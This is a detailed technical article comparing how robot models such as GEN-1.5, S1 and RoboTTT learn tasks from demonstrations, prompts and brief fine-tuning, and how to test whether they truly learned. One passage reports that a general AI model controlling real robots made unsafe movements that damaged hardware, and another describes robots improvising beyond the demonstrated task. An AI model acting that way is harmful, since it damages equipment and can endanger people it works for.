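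"Few-shot" also means something different for GPT-3 and Generalist. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed however many examples it received, while Generalist's few-shot result comes from fine-tuning on about 50 demonstrations, which changes the weights. GEN-1.5 could not fit that many in its window, because even at three seconds each they would last two and a half minutes. Its published results therefore don't yet show the steady gain from adding more examples to the prompt that made prompting GPT-3 so useful.

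GPT-3's results on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA also show why a one-shot score needs a baseline. The model answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The first example added only 3.7 percentage points, so most of the one-shot score came from what the model had already learned in training.

Investors and researchers who speak of a "GPT moment" mean different things by it. Radical Ventures, which led Generalist's latest funding round, wrote that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories, whom it did not name, had hailed GEN-1.5 as the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". It also called the model the first in robotics to learn tasks "not contained within its training data" from brief demonstrations. Generalist makes the weaker claim that it did not engineer the test tasks into the data beforehand. According to Li Yuan, the result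 reminded Ted Xiao, the former Gemini Robotics researcher, of his first use of GPT-3.

For Paxton, a GPT moment means that people without a robotics doctorate or long industry experience can use a robot to solve their own problems. He argues that demonstrations suit this purpose because they are intuitive and much more precise than a written instruction. Skild AI, a rival whose model S1 also learns from prompts, considers in-context learning the main purpose of pretraining. Its co-founder Abhinav Gupta told The Next Web (2026) that a GPT moment was starting and would happen over the next year to year and a half, but he was talking about the number of robots at work in factories and warehouses. A robot that succeeds 59% of the time might meet Paxton's definition for some tasks, but it would contribute little to the deployment Gupta described.

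Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, gives a more cautious version of the analogy. He places robot learning today between the period that produced GPT-3, when developers trained on whatever text they could find, and the following one, when they selected their data more carefully. But robotics has no equivalent of the internet to supply readily available data, and he calls the field "science rich and data poor". He also expects that robots, like language models, will need reinforcement learning as well as imitation of people to become reliable. If he is right, better prompting would make robots easier to instruct but would not make them reliable.

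The analogy with GPT-3 also helps explain what Generalist could mean by reminding a model of something it "nearly knows". In the company's illustration of prompting, a language model is given the question of who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, along with the answer, and then has to say who wrote *War and Peace*. The example shows the model what kind of answer to give, but Tolstoy's name has to come from pretraining. Research suggests that language models commonly use examples this way. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models draw mostly on the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and less on the exact pairing of question and answer.

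A physical prompt could work in the same way. A demonstration of grippers opening a pouch may be enough to trigger an unzipping motion that the model learned from other people's bags and jackets, even if the model uses few of the demonstration's details. That would be adequate for opening a pouch, but it would be a problem if the details mattered, for instance if the operator wanted the robot to hold the pouch by its left corner because the right one was torn.

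*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training, and defines its terms to cover both. The same question applies to GEN-1.5. The answer may well lie between the two, and differ from task to task. GEN-1.5's chained and simulated prompts suggest that it can recombine familiar skills in situations it has not seen, but they do not show that a few seconds of demonstration can teach it a movement it lacks.

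Li Yuan reported that Fan called himself cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5 and said the value of a single demonstration depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data. People made some of Generalist's recordings in homes, where zips, jars and wallets are common, so the pretraining data may include similar tasks. Generalist could check this with a method it used for a different experiment, in which a robot swept a block into a bowl. The company searched descriptions of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes and published approximately the closest matches. It has not published the same search for the ten one-shot tasks. If the closest scenes showed other people opening other jars, the 59% would measure how well GEN-1.5 recognises a familiar task, and its success on unfamiliar tasks would still be unknown.

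## Teaching GEN-1.5 with minutes of data and a few training steps

GEN-1.5 can also learn a task from about 50 demonstrations and ten gradient steps, a middle option between a single prompt and an hour of robot data. The demonstrations last five minutes in total, or roughly six seconds each. Generalist reports an average success rate of 83% on its short test tasks after this training, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The robot fails about one time in six, compared with two in five after a single prompt.

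The company also tried one gradient step on one minute of data, which would hold about ten such demonstrations. The robot then succeeded 66.5% of the time on a single held-out task, meaning one kept out of the model's earlier training. Prompting averaged 59% across ten tasks, but a prompt might have worked just as well on that particular task, so the result doesn't show that one gradient step generally beats a prompt.

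### What one gradient step does

Suppose the task is twisting the lid off a jar. The computer samples short sequences from the recordings to form a batch B. It then calculates how much probability the policy gives to each recorded action a after the matching observation o, and combines the results into one number, the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/|B|) Σ log π_θ(a | o)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and |B| is the number of examples in the batch. The loss is low when the policy makes the recorded actions likely. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, give this as the standard loss for behavioural cloning, though Generalist has not published its own version. One gradient step changes the weights to

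θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far they move.

An invented model with a single weight w, the angle in degrees by which the robot turns the lid, illustrates the effect. Pretraining has left w at 45, the recordings show turns of 90, and the loss is the squared error (w − 90)². The gradient is 2(w − 90), which is −90 at w = 45. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w from 45 to 54. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten steps w is about 85. A learning rate of 0.5 would reach 90 in one step, but a rate of 1 would overshoot to 135.

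Generalist found that one-step training worked better with larger batches and with higher learning rates, like the one in this example. A larger batch probably helps because the averaged update depends less on the quirks of any one recording. The company used settings similar to those in pretraining and did not tune them for such short training, so better results may be possible.

Ten steps is far fewer than the tens of thousands typical of earlier robot models. In their simulated experiments, Yadav and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps and scheduled its decline over 30,000, so ten steps would cover only the first 1% of the warm-up.

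However, step counts can exaggerate the difference, because one step may process ten sequences or ten thousand. Generalist has not published its batch size. With batches as large as those common in pretraining, ten steps could go over the same five minutes of recordings many times. Even so, the company says the method needs orders of magnitude less computing per task than heavy fine-tuning.

Generalist compares the method to test-time training, which changes a model's weights during use to suit the case at hand. Huang and colleagues describe one robotic version, RoboTTT, which updates part of its network while the robot is working.

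### What the small weight change shows

Ten training steps on held-out tasks change GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. The smallest weight change in Generalist's July project with new tools was more than 16 times as large. Generalist takes the small change as a sign that fine-tuning "slightly reconfigures knowledge already present" rather than building new representations.

Some evidence from other models supports this. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot models on a series of tasks until success on the earlier ones fell, then restored the lost skills with a few fine-tuning steps. The models had learned those tasks before, so fast learning can be a sign that a model's weights already contain much of a skill.

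But the size of the weight change is weak evidence by itself. Ten steps at a modest learning rate cannot move the weights far, whether the model trains on useful demonstrations or on recordings of random arm movements. The 83% success rate after such a small change is more informative, although without a baseline it is unclear how much of that success the ten steps added.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on the output. For example, one unit in a network might multiply each of 10,000 inputs, all +1 or −1, by a weight of size s and add up the results. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 100 × s. If every weight then shifts by 0.15% of its size in the direction that raises the total, the shifts don't cancel. They add 0.0015 × 10,000 × s = 15 × s, which is about 15% of the typical total. Such effects can build up across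 the many layers of a large model.

Generalist also plotted the weight changes and found that each task moved the weights in a different direction. This suggests that the model learned something specific to each task, because if the ten steps had mainly adjusted it to the robot's cameras or grippers, the changes would probably have pointed in similar directions. However, a model with billions of weights can change in so many directions that two training runs may differ for incidental reasons, such as which recordings the computer sampled. Yadav and colleagues found that even successive stretches of 100 steps on a single task moved the weights in clearly different directions. Generalist could check this by training several times on the same task and comparing the differences between those runs with the differences between tasks.

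A more direct test measures how well the model predicts successful demonstrations before it trains on them. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for models that generate motion through flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement over several steps. The test calculates the error ‖û − u‖² between the direction û in which the model first moves the noise and the direction u given by the demonstrated action.

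Across four families of models, the errors were larger for robots and settings missing from pretraining than for familiar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 17 simulated tasks, using 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations per task. The score before fine-tuning helped predict how success would change as the number of demonstrations grew, but the relationship was not significant for models that had already trained on the same simulator.

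Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's failure without training doesn't show how much training it needs. A robot that never opens the jar may not have learned the movement at all, or it may only be gripping the lid slightly too high. Operators cannot yet use their score to decide how many demonstrations to record, and a lower error did not always mean higher success after fine-tuning, especially when the robot used a different format for its actions. Still, Generalist already tracks prediction error on recordings held back from pretraining. If it published the same measure for its test tasks, taken before the first gradient step, that would be better evidence of what the model had already learned than the size of the weight change is.

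### Storing a skill in a prompt or in the weights

Huang and colleagues note that the term "one-shot" does not specify where a skill is stored, because a single demonstration can serve as a prompt or as data for a gradient step. The table compares storing the skill in the prompt with storing it in the model's weights.

| | Prompt | Ten gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching data | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | About 50 demonstrations, five minutes in total |
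| Average success | 59% | 83% |
| Where the skill is stored | Context window | Weights |
| Window left for live observations | 18 to 27 seconds | All 30 seconds |
| How to remove the skill | Delete the recording | Restore the earlier weights |
| Effect on other tasks | Ends when the prompt is gone | Can last until someone restores the weights |

A company that fine-tunes the model for many tasks could save a full set of weights for each one. Generalist has not published GEN-1.5's size, but a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 tasks would need 1.4 terabytes. The company could instead save the five minutes of recordings for each task and repeat the ten training steps whenever it needs that task again. This would save space but make switching between tasks slower, and the company would have to check that each retrained model worked as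 well as the original.

Learning a new task can damage a model's old skills. This matters little when each task has its own set of weights, because the jar-opening version doesn't need to unzip pouches, but it is a problem when one set of weights has to handle every task. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model controlling a simulated robot on two block-stacking tasks. It reached 93% success on them, but its average success rate on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and six of the ten fell to zero.

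This can happen even with small datasets. Garg and colleagues trained a real robot on only 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, or 2.2 minutes of data. Before the training, the robot was bad at grasping but still moved toward the right container in 25% of its attempts to pick up an object and put it away. After the training, that rate fell to 0%.

Training on old tasks alongside the new one can prevent much of the damage. Garg and colleagues recorded the original model attempting the ten earlier simulated tasks, then mixed ten recordings of each, including failed attempts, into the training data. Average success on the earlier tasks was then 70.6%, and success at stacking rose to 98%.

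Real data from the old tasks can work even better. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, two pretrained models learned ten object-handling tasks one after another. When they trained only on the newest task, average success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 percentage points for one model and 75 for the other. When they also trained on about 20% of the old data, success hardly fell.

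These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, which normally takes far more than ten steps, so GEN-1.5 probably forgets less. Generalist has not reported how well the model does other tasks after the ten steps. Anyone with access to the model could test this by comparing the old and new weights on those tasks. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest restoring the old weights to test what an update contributed.

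### How many steps to take

Generalist doesn't name the tasks on which a prompt worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data, or say how much better it worked. The prompt may have done better because it gives the model the whole demonstration at once, while a few small steps move the weights only part of the way, as in the invented lid-turning example, where the weight had reached 54 degrees on its way to 90. A prompt is also quicker to try, so an operator could reasonably start with one and record more demonstrations only if the robot fails too often.

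Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises less after more training steps, even when those steps raise its success on the demonstrated task. This is presumably because its weights move further from the pretrained ones, which narrows the range of behaviour it can draw on. After one step on recordings of a block being put into a bowl, the robot was given a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. It removed the paper, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back, though none of the recordings included paper. Some improvisation remains after ten steps, when a model fine-tuned on a jar lid could still open cups and bottles it had never seen. Other lightly trained models swept up a block with a banana or a dustpan, though the recordings showed a brush.

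Models that had learned only to put one block into one bowl sometimes improvised and went on to sort blocks by colour, which would be a mistake if the operator wanted the other blocks left alone. Generalist's GEN-1 announcement had already described unplanned behaviour as a strength but "at times a liability". Operators therefore have to weigh how closely a model imitates the demonstrations against how well it copes with situations the demonstrations don't cover.

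Results from Yadav and colleagues suggest that it is hard to get this balance right by adjusting only the amount of training. They fine-tuned models on roughly 50 to 100 demonstrations. As training continued, the models got worse at other tasks, and eventually some also got worse at the new task under the same conditions as in the demonstrations. A lower learning rate kept the weights closer to the pretrained ones and preserved more of the models' old skills. But it made the models worse at the new task when objects or backgrounds changed, so staying close to the pretrained weights does not guarantee that a robot will adapt well.

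Their solution was to fine-tune fully and then blend the old and new weights:

θ_blend = (1 − α) θ_pre + α θ_ft

Here θ_pre is the pretrained set of weights, θ_ft is the fine-tuned set, and α is the share taken from the fine-tuned set. Intermediate values of α worked best. On real robots, the blended models had about 40% higher success in unfamiliar versions of the new task than the best earlier fine-tuning methods. When α was close to zero, so was success in the simulated tests.

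GEN-1.5 succeeds with weights very close to its pretrained ones, perhaps because its pretraining covered more of what the tasks require. Yadav and colleagues also found that blending helped more when the original model had trained on more data. Generalist has not published how success and improvisation differ after one, ten and several hundred training steps, so for now an operator would have to test each task to find the best number.

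## Choosing what to show: language, video or recorded motion

A robot can learn from a prompt or a gradient step only what the teaching material contains. An operator can describe a task in words, film a person doing it, or record it with a device that captures movement as well as images. Most of Generalist's physical prompts include recorded motion, because its handheld grippers capture it. Other developers teach their robots with plain video. In 2026, general-purpose AI models began to carry out a range of robot tasks from written instructions alone.

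### What each form carries

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* gives "Hand me the mug" as an instruction that needs no elaboration. The words name the object and the result, and almost any safe grasp works, so a robot that can already pick up mugs can start at once.

As Paxton points out, the instruction "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, how to arrange the labels, or that the jars belong against one side of the fridge. A patient person could write all this down, but a video of someone unpacking one bag would show it, along with the order of the steps.

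*Zero-WAM* (2026) includes a test of whether video conveys order better than words. A robot had to move three objects in a random order. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with a model that followed a human video, and 10.0% of the time with a different model that received a detailed written description. The models differed as well as the prompts, so the video may not account for the whole gap.

Unlike video alone, a recording with motion data includes the gripper's position, angle and opening width at each moment. This matters most when objects have to fit together. Generalist gives the example of seating two Lego bricks, which is far easier to show than to describe.

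*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared all three forms on the task of unscrewing a bottle cap. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled two robot arms. Given only a written instruction, it failed all three attempts. It succeeded in two of three attempts after receiving a video of a robot doing the task, and in all three when it also received the recorded motion. The model received only 13 still frames from the video but 205 samples of the motion, which showed how the arms moved between frames.

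One extra success in three attempts means little by itself, but in the runs that the researchers examined closely, the arms also matched the demonstrated angles better with the motion data. Their other test, removing and reinserting a plug, can't be used as evidence because the paper's table lists two successes in three attempts with motion data, while its text lists none.

Recorded motion can be informative enough for a model with no robot training to use. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, turned a demonstration into a table with one row per moment. Each row paired a compressed camera image and the arm's state with the movements that followed. A model pretrained to predict missing values in tables then predicted the robot's next movements from its current camera image. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded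 62.7% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 49.3% on another. With five, its success rate on the first set rose to 81.3%.

The table model also followed the demonstration rather than repeating a learned behavior. When Xu and colleagues kept the starting scene the same and changed only the demonstration, the robot achieved the newly demonstrated goal 75.6% of the time. Running the same method on Generalist's ten tasks would help show how much of GEN-1.5's success depends on its pretraining.

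A prompt that contains more information is not always clearer. As Li, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*, a visual demonstration conveys movements, objects, spatial relations and a goal all at once, without indicating which of them the robot should follow. For example, the instruction "Put the milk in the fridge door" specifies the goal more clearly than a video in which the milk ends up there.

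### S1 and ten-minute videos

Skild released S1 in August 2026, the same month as GEN-1.5. It trained S1 on separate tasks, with a demonstration as the only indication of which task to do. If a kitchen has a kettle, a cup and a sponge, only the demonstration shows whether to pour or wipe. The demonstration could come from a different room, camera angle or embodiment, so copying the demonstrator's positions would not work. S1 therefore had to learn to infer the demonstrator's intent and keep track of its own progress.

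Skild then tested S1 on tasks missing from its training data, including potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. These tasks take up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps. S1 received one video of each. Some required new movements as well as new sequences. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the company had searched its millions of hours of data for any example of flipping and found none (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

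To measure what video adds, Skild trained two models on the same data, with the same computing power and nearly the same architecture. One took video prompts and the other written instructions. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the video-prompted model succeeded at 66% of the steps in unseen tasks and the language-prompted model at 9%. This is much cleaner evidence for video than the Zero-WAM comparison, but Skild's announcement does not give the wording of the instructions, and a detailed list of steps might have done better than a short command.

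Language prompts did better than video prompts in one case, when the models had only 1,000 hours of training data and the tasks were in that data. The language-prompted model succeeded at 53% of steps and the video-prompted model at 43%. Skild AI suggests that a model with little training data can overfit to a video, which contains far more detail than a sentence. Video overtook language as the training data grew. A developer with a small dataset and a fixed list of tasks may therefore be better off with written instructions.

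The 66% is a score for individual steps, not a rate of finished jobs. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that it could attempt the next one. For example, if the robot dropped the plant beside the pot, someone could put the plant in so that the watering could still be graded. This is sensible because an early failure would otherwise leave the rest of the task untested.

If each step succeeded 66% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish a ten-step job without help 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). Finishing a 20-step job half the time would require about 97% success per step. Real failures probably cluster in certain steps or tasks, so the true rate of finished jobs, which Skild has not published, could be anywhere from zero to about 66%.

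Skild AI also estimates that one video is as effective as about 380 teleoperated demonstrations. It fine-tuned the language-prompted model on between one and 2,000 demonstrations of unseen tasks, then estimated how many that model would need to match the video-prompted model's 66%. If each demonstration took two minutes, recording 380 of them would take almost 13 hours. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model outperformed the video-prompted model, reaching 86%.

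The figure of 380 depends heavily on Skild's choice to fine-tune a model that started at 9%. Fine-tuning the video-prompted model might have produced a similar gain with far fewer demonstrations, but the company did not report trying it.

The plant-potting test shows how quickly an operator can prepare a video prompt. Staff started recording at 9:16 p.m. and had one video by 9:22, and S1 began the task at 9:27, 11 minutes after recording started. Those 11 minutes include no testing. Moving furniture and setting up the scene took twice as long, 22 minutes from when the soil, pot, plant and watering can arrived at 8:54.

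The scene in the video doesn't have to match the robot's scene exactly. S1 still worked when Skild moved the objects by 30 centimetres and turned them by 45 degrees, or replaced them with others that served the same purpose. Its success fell significantly only when the new layout meant doing half the actions with the opposite arm. An operator should therefore place the objects so that the robot can use the same hand as the demonstrator. S1 can also depart from the video when necessary. In one example, the video showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, so it watered the plant with the cup.

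### RoboTTT and fast weights

GEN-1.5 keeps a demonstration in its context window, which holds up to 30 seconds of input. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, July 2026), a project by NVIDIA and Stanford, compressed the demonstration into small networks inside a larger robot model. The researchers call the weights of these small networks fast weights because they keep changing while the robot operates. The model's other weights stay fixed.

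At each moment t, the model computes three sets of numbers from its latest input: a key K, a value V and a query Q. The key works roughly as a label for the moment, and the value as the information to store under that label. One gradient step then adjusts the fast weights W so that the small network f produces the value when it receives the key:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇‖f(K_t) − V_t‖²

The model then retrieves information by passing the query through the updated network, and uses the output f(Q_t) to choose its next motion.

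Suppose f just multiplies its input by a weight, which starts at 0. The key is 1, the value is 2 and the learning rate η is 0.25. The first update raises the weight to 1, so a query of 1 now returns 1. If the same key and value come up again, the weight rises to 1.5, and the answer gets closer to 2. The network stays the same size however long the robot runs, so a long history doesn't slow it down. Jiang and colleagues pretrained the model on stretches of up to 8,000 timesteps, or more than four minutes.

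The researchers tested one-shot learning by having a robot assemble electronic circuits from snap-together parts. The task had 80 configurations, which differed in the components used, their order and the number of pieces. The researchers trained the model on 20 configurations and kept the other 60 for testing. For each training configuration, they recorded 5 to 20 videos of a person building it by hand and paired each video with a robot run of the same configuration. The video updated only the fast weights, and the model then had to predict the robot's actions. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build.

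After one human video of an unseen configuration, the robot built the right circuit in six of ten trials. A version with a simpler kind of memory failed all ten because it picked up the wrong components or assembled them in the wrong order. This is good evidence that the fast weights helped the robot follow the video. However, the robot had already trained on six hours of robot data for circuit assembly, and the video showed it which variant to build.

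Written instructions worked about as well in this case. Jiang and colleagues recorded 13 successes in 20 trials when the instruction specified the configuration. A circuit is easy to describe in words because its parts have names and fixed places. The video would be more useful to someone who wants a copy of a circuit but doesn't know the names of its parts.

### Emergent and trained ability

Generalist reports that it did nothing specific to make GEN-1.5 follow demonstrations, whereas S1, RoboTTT and *HOST* (2026) were trained specifically to do so. The HOST model first finds the point in a human video that matches the robot's own progress, then predicts what the robot's cameras should show next and derives the robot's movements from that prediction.

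| | GEN-1.5 | S1 | RoboTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it came to follow demonstrations | Emerged from general pretraining | Trained on demonstration prompts | Trained on paired human videos and robot runs |
| Usual prompt | Video and recorded motion | Video | Video |
| Length of the test tasks | Seconds | Up to ten minutes | About one minute |
| Earlier training on the task | None intended | None | Six hours of robot data on other configurations |
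| Result after one demonstration | 59% of attempts | 66% of steps, with interventions | 6 of 10 attempts |

The three results cannot show which approach works best because they measure very different things, despite looking similar. Finding out would require testing the models on the same tasks with the same prompts.

Training a model specifically to learn from demonstrations forces it to use them, as S1 had to. GEN-1.5 could often continue an ordinary recording from the last few moments alone, so its training probably did less to teach it to use older input. But training like S1's requires more data preparation. Skild had to divide its data into tasks, and Jiang and colleagues had to match human videos to robot runs, while Generalist could use continuous recordings of people at work.

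Skild AI objects that competing demonstrations of in-context learning, including those of GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT, mostly cover tasks that are short or already in the training data. Pathak told Wessling that S1's tasks "are not three-second, four-second tasks, not those tiny, simple tasks". Generalist agrees that its own tasks are short, calling them "simple and short-horizon" in its announcement, but how closely they resemble its pretraining data is still unknown.

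The objection has some merit, since a robot that can unzip a pouch may still be unable to keep track of a ten-minute job, and GEN-1.5's window is too short to hold a demonstration of one. Skild has shown more ambitious tasks than Generalist, but its videos show only that S1 can do long tasks at least sometimes. They don't show that S1 is more reliable, and Skild hasn't published how often it finishes a whole job without interventions. Pathak himself said that S1 was not quite ready for people's homes.

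### General AI models as robot controllers

GPT-6 Astra, the model that unscrewed the bottle cap for Cheng and colleagues, was not built to control robots. At each turn it received camera images and chose an action, such as moving a gripper to a new position, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. Such a model can already interpret a wide range of instructions, so there is less need to show it a task.

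In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts without any demonstration, and ranked above all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which succeeded 19.3% of the time. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.9% of the time with the same controls.

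GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks that depend on meaning. It succeeded 40% of the time on a task that required solving an equation, while the best specialised model never completed that task. GPT-6 Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes, while the best specialised model succeeded 59% of the time. The researchers halted their tests on real robots after GPT-6 Astra's unsafe movements damaged hardware.

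Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a demonstration helped, using 340 matched pairs of tasks and layouts in simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.9% of the time with no demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from one demonstration, and 12.9% with a written account of the same movements. The five-point drop with images and positions could be chance, but the ten-point drop with the written account is probably too large for that. The researchers suggest that the model may have already understood the tasks and lacked only precision, or that it copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout. Their basic prompt also described each task and its scoring stages, which left less for a demonstration to explain.

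*RoboICL* (2026) found the opposite with the same model on a real arm. Across three tasks (putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a bridge), the average progress score rose from 14 with no demonstrations to 63 with one and 79 with three. An expert gave the demonstrations by teleoperating the arm. Each average rests on only five trials per task, and the score gives credit for unfinished attempts, but the gain is too large to dismiss. Cheng and colleagues also saw gains from human videos. Their robot picked up a towel in two of three attempts with a video and in none without.

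How a model receives the demonstration may explain part of the disagreement. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, GPT-6 Astra directed a specialised robot model through long simulated tasks. When the objects had swapped places, it succeeded 72% of the time with written notes alone and 66% with a full demonstration video. Success rose to 84% when the model could look up a short clip of the step it was working on, such as the demonstrator gripping a pot by its handle.

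Other groups got good results without any demonstration. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), general models succeeded in 83.3% of attempts at a simulated benchmark and 15 of 20 attempts on real robots. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) let a general model write and run programs as it worked, and reached at least 80% success in seven of eight real-robot setups.

Speed and precision remain the main obstacles. Even with a human video, Cheng and colleagues' robot took 19 minutes on average on the towel task. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a November survey, lists precision and fast-changing situations as weaknesses. But *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) found that the models' best performance on its robot-arm tests doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, while the lowest cost per subtask fell by a factor of 6.2. If this continues, written instructions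 will soon be enough for many tasks that now need a demonstration.

### Which form to use

| Task | What to give the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar action with a result that is easy to name | Words | Handing over a mug |
| A particular final arrangement | Words and a picture of the result | Laying out fruit in set places |
| A new sequence or a preferred method | Video, if the model can follow it | Potting a plant |
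| A movement that depends on exact angles or contact | Recorded motion | Unscrewing a bottle cap |
| A job that must rarely fail | Many demonstrations and fine-tuning | Folding boxes all day |

The evidence that pictures help is the weakest. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a picture of the finished arrangement, and it arranged fruit correctly in all three attempts, but they reported no success rate without a picture.

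An operator who is unsure what to show can start with words, which take almost no effort, and watch how the robot fails. If it puts the milk on the wrong shelf, it has misunderstood the task, and a video could help. If it reaches for the right shelf but drops the milk, it needs recorded motion, more training or a better gripper, and replaying the same video is unlikely to help. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, the model looked up about 21 clips per failed attempt and four per successful one. The extra lookups usually happened because the model kept returning to a grasp or a door that the robot could not manage.

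## Testing whether the robot has learned the task

A robot that puts a marker into a cup after a demonstration may have learned nothing from it. If a marker and an empty cup are the only objects on the table, the robot might do the same without the demonstration. To find out, an operator has to change the demonstration but keep the scene the same, and then change the scene. Huang and colleagues propose most of the comparisons described here.

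### Changing the demonstration

Suppose a marker, a cup and a tray are on the table, and the robot's task is to put the marker into the cup. The operator first runs the robot with no demonstration and counts how often the marker ends up in the cup. The operator then demonstrates the task and counts again. Finally, the operator demonstrates a different task equally possible in this scene, such as putting the marker on the tray.

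These invented results show that a 59% success rate after the right demonstration can mean very different things. The first three columns give how often the marker ends up in the cup.

| No demonstration | Cup demonstration | Tray demonstration | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 57% | The robot puts markers into cups anyway |
| 10% | 59% | 55% | Any demonstration sets the robot going, but it ignores which task it was shown |
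| 10% | 59% | 5%, and usually on the tray instead | The robot follows the demonstration |

Huang and colleagues describe cases where such controls mattered. A simulated navigation system called NOLO reached its goal 43.7% of the time with a video of the building and 33.6% without, so most of its success did not depend on the video. In the LIBERO-CF benchmark, robot models given unusual instructions in familiar scenes often performed the task they associated with the scene instead.

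The operator should also record what the robot tried to do, separately from whether it succeeded. A robot that carries the marker to the cup but drops it has probably learned the task, while one that sets it neatly on the tray has not.

With GEN-1.5, the operator would have to clear the context window between attempts so that no earlier demonstration remains. Leaving out the demonstration gives the model more room for live observations, which could affect the result. A fairer control might fill the same space with an irrelevant recording, such as one of hands resting on a table.

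The person who resets the scene should not know which recording is loaded, because they might place the marker where it favors the right one. The robotics team TRI runs its tests blind and in random order, with 50 real attempts for each task, model and condition, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

Generalist has published a success rate only for trials with the right demonstration. Its pencil-pouch video, in which the operator switches prompts, comes closest to testing the robot with a demonstration of a different task. But the pouch is closed at the first prompt and open by the second, so the robot may be able to infer the next step from the open pouch and the money inside, without the prompt. A cleaner test would start with the pouch open and money inside every time, and give the robot a demonstration of either taking out the money or zipping the pouch shut.

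### Changing the scene

If the robot does follow demonstrations, the operator can test how well it handles changes. Moving the marker and cup tests whether the robot is just replaying the recorded motion, as Devol's machine did. Replacing the marker with a spoon, then the cup with a jar, and then both, shows whether it depends on the recorded objects. Huang and colleagues also suggest adding objects that look right but cannot do the job, such as a cup with a sealed lid. Changing the lighting shows whether the robot depends on particular shadows or brightness.

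Robots can handle some of these changes but not others. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) classifies the changes a test can include. It found that vision-language-action models struggled with several kinds of change in meaning, despite pretraining on web text.

Huang and colleagues recommend repeating all three demonstration conditions with each set of objects. If the robot puts a spoon into a jar as often without a demonstration as with one, its success does not show that it applied what it learned from the marker and cup. With four sets of objects, this makes 12 combinations, before any change in position or lighting.

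A changed scene can differ from the demonstration, from the model's training data, or from both. Skild AI tested these differences separately for S1. When the scene differed so much from the training conditions that half the actions needed the opposite arm, success dropped up to three times as much for the language-prompted model as for the video-prompted one. S1 still completed the task when Skild changed the lighting and moved objects during attempts, but the company gave no success rate for these tests.

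### Whether a task is new

None of these tests can show that a task was new to the model. As Jim Fan pointed out about GEN-1.5, the result depends on how far a task is from the training data. Skild AI quotes him as saying that with enough data, a model "just knows" what to do in a scene similar to its training. Ideally, developers would report success on tasks at several distances from the training data. Skild does this coarsely by separating tasks in its training data from tasks outside it.

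When the training data are private, only the company can measure how far a test task is from them. Generalist writes that it prompts GEN-1.5 "without regard to the pretraining data distribution", which is different from choosing tasks that are missing from the data.

Generalist has published only one search, which covered 1,891,392 scenes. It looked for activities similar to the block-sweeping task, in which a robot trained with a brush also used a dustpan. Generalist reports that the closest activities bear little resemblance to the task and that, to the best of its knowledge, no pretraining recording shows anyone using a dustpan this way.

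This is useful evidence, but the search could find only what the text descriptions mention. If the scenes cover the half a million hours that Generalist had in April, they average about 16 minutes each. A description such as "cleaning the kitchen" could easily leave out a few seconds with a dustpan. A search that also compared images and movements would probably catch more of these moments.

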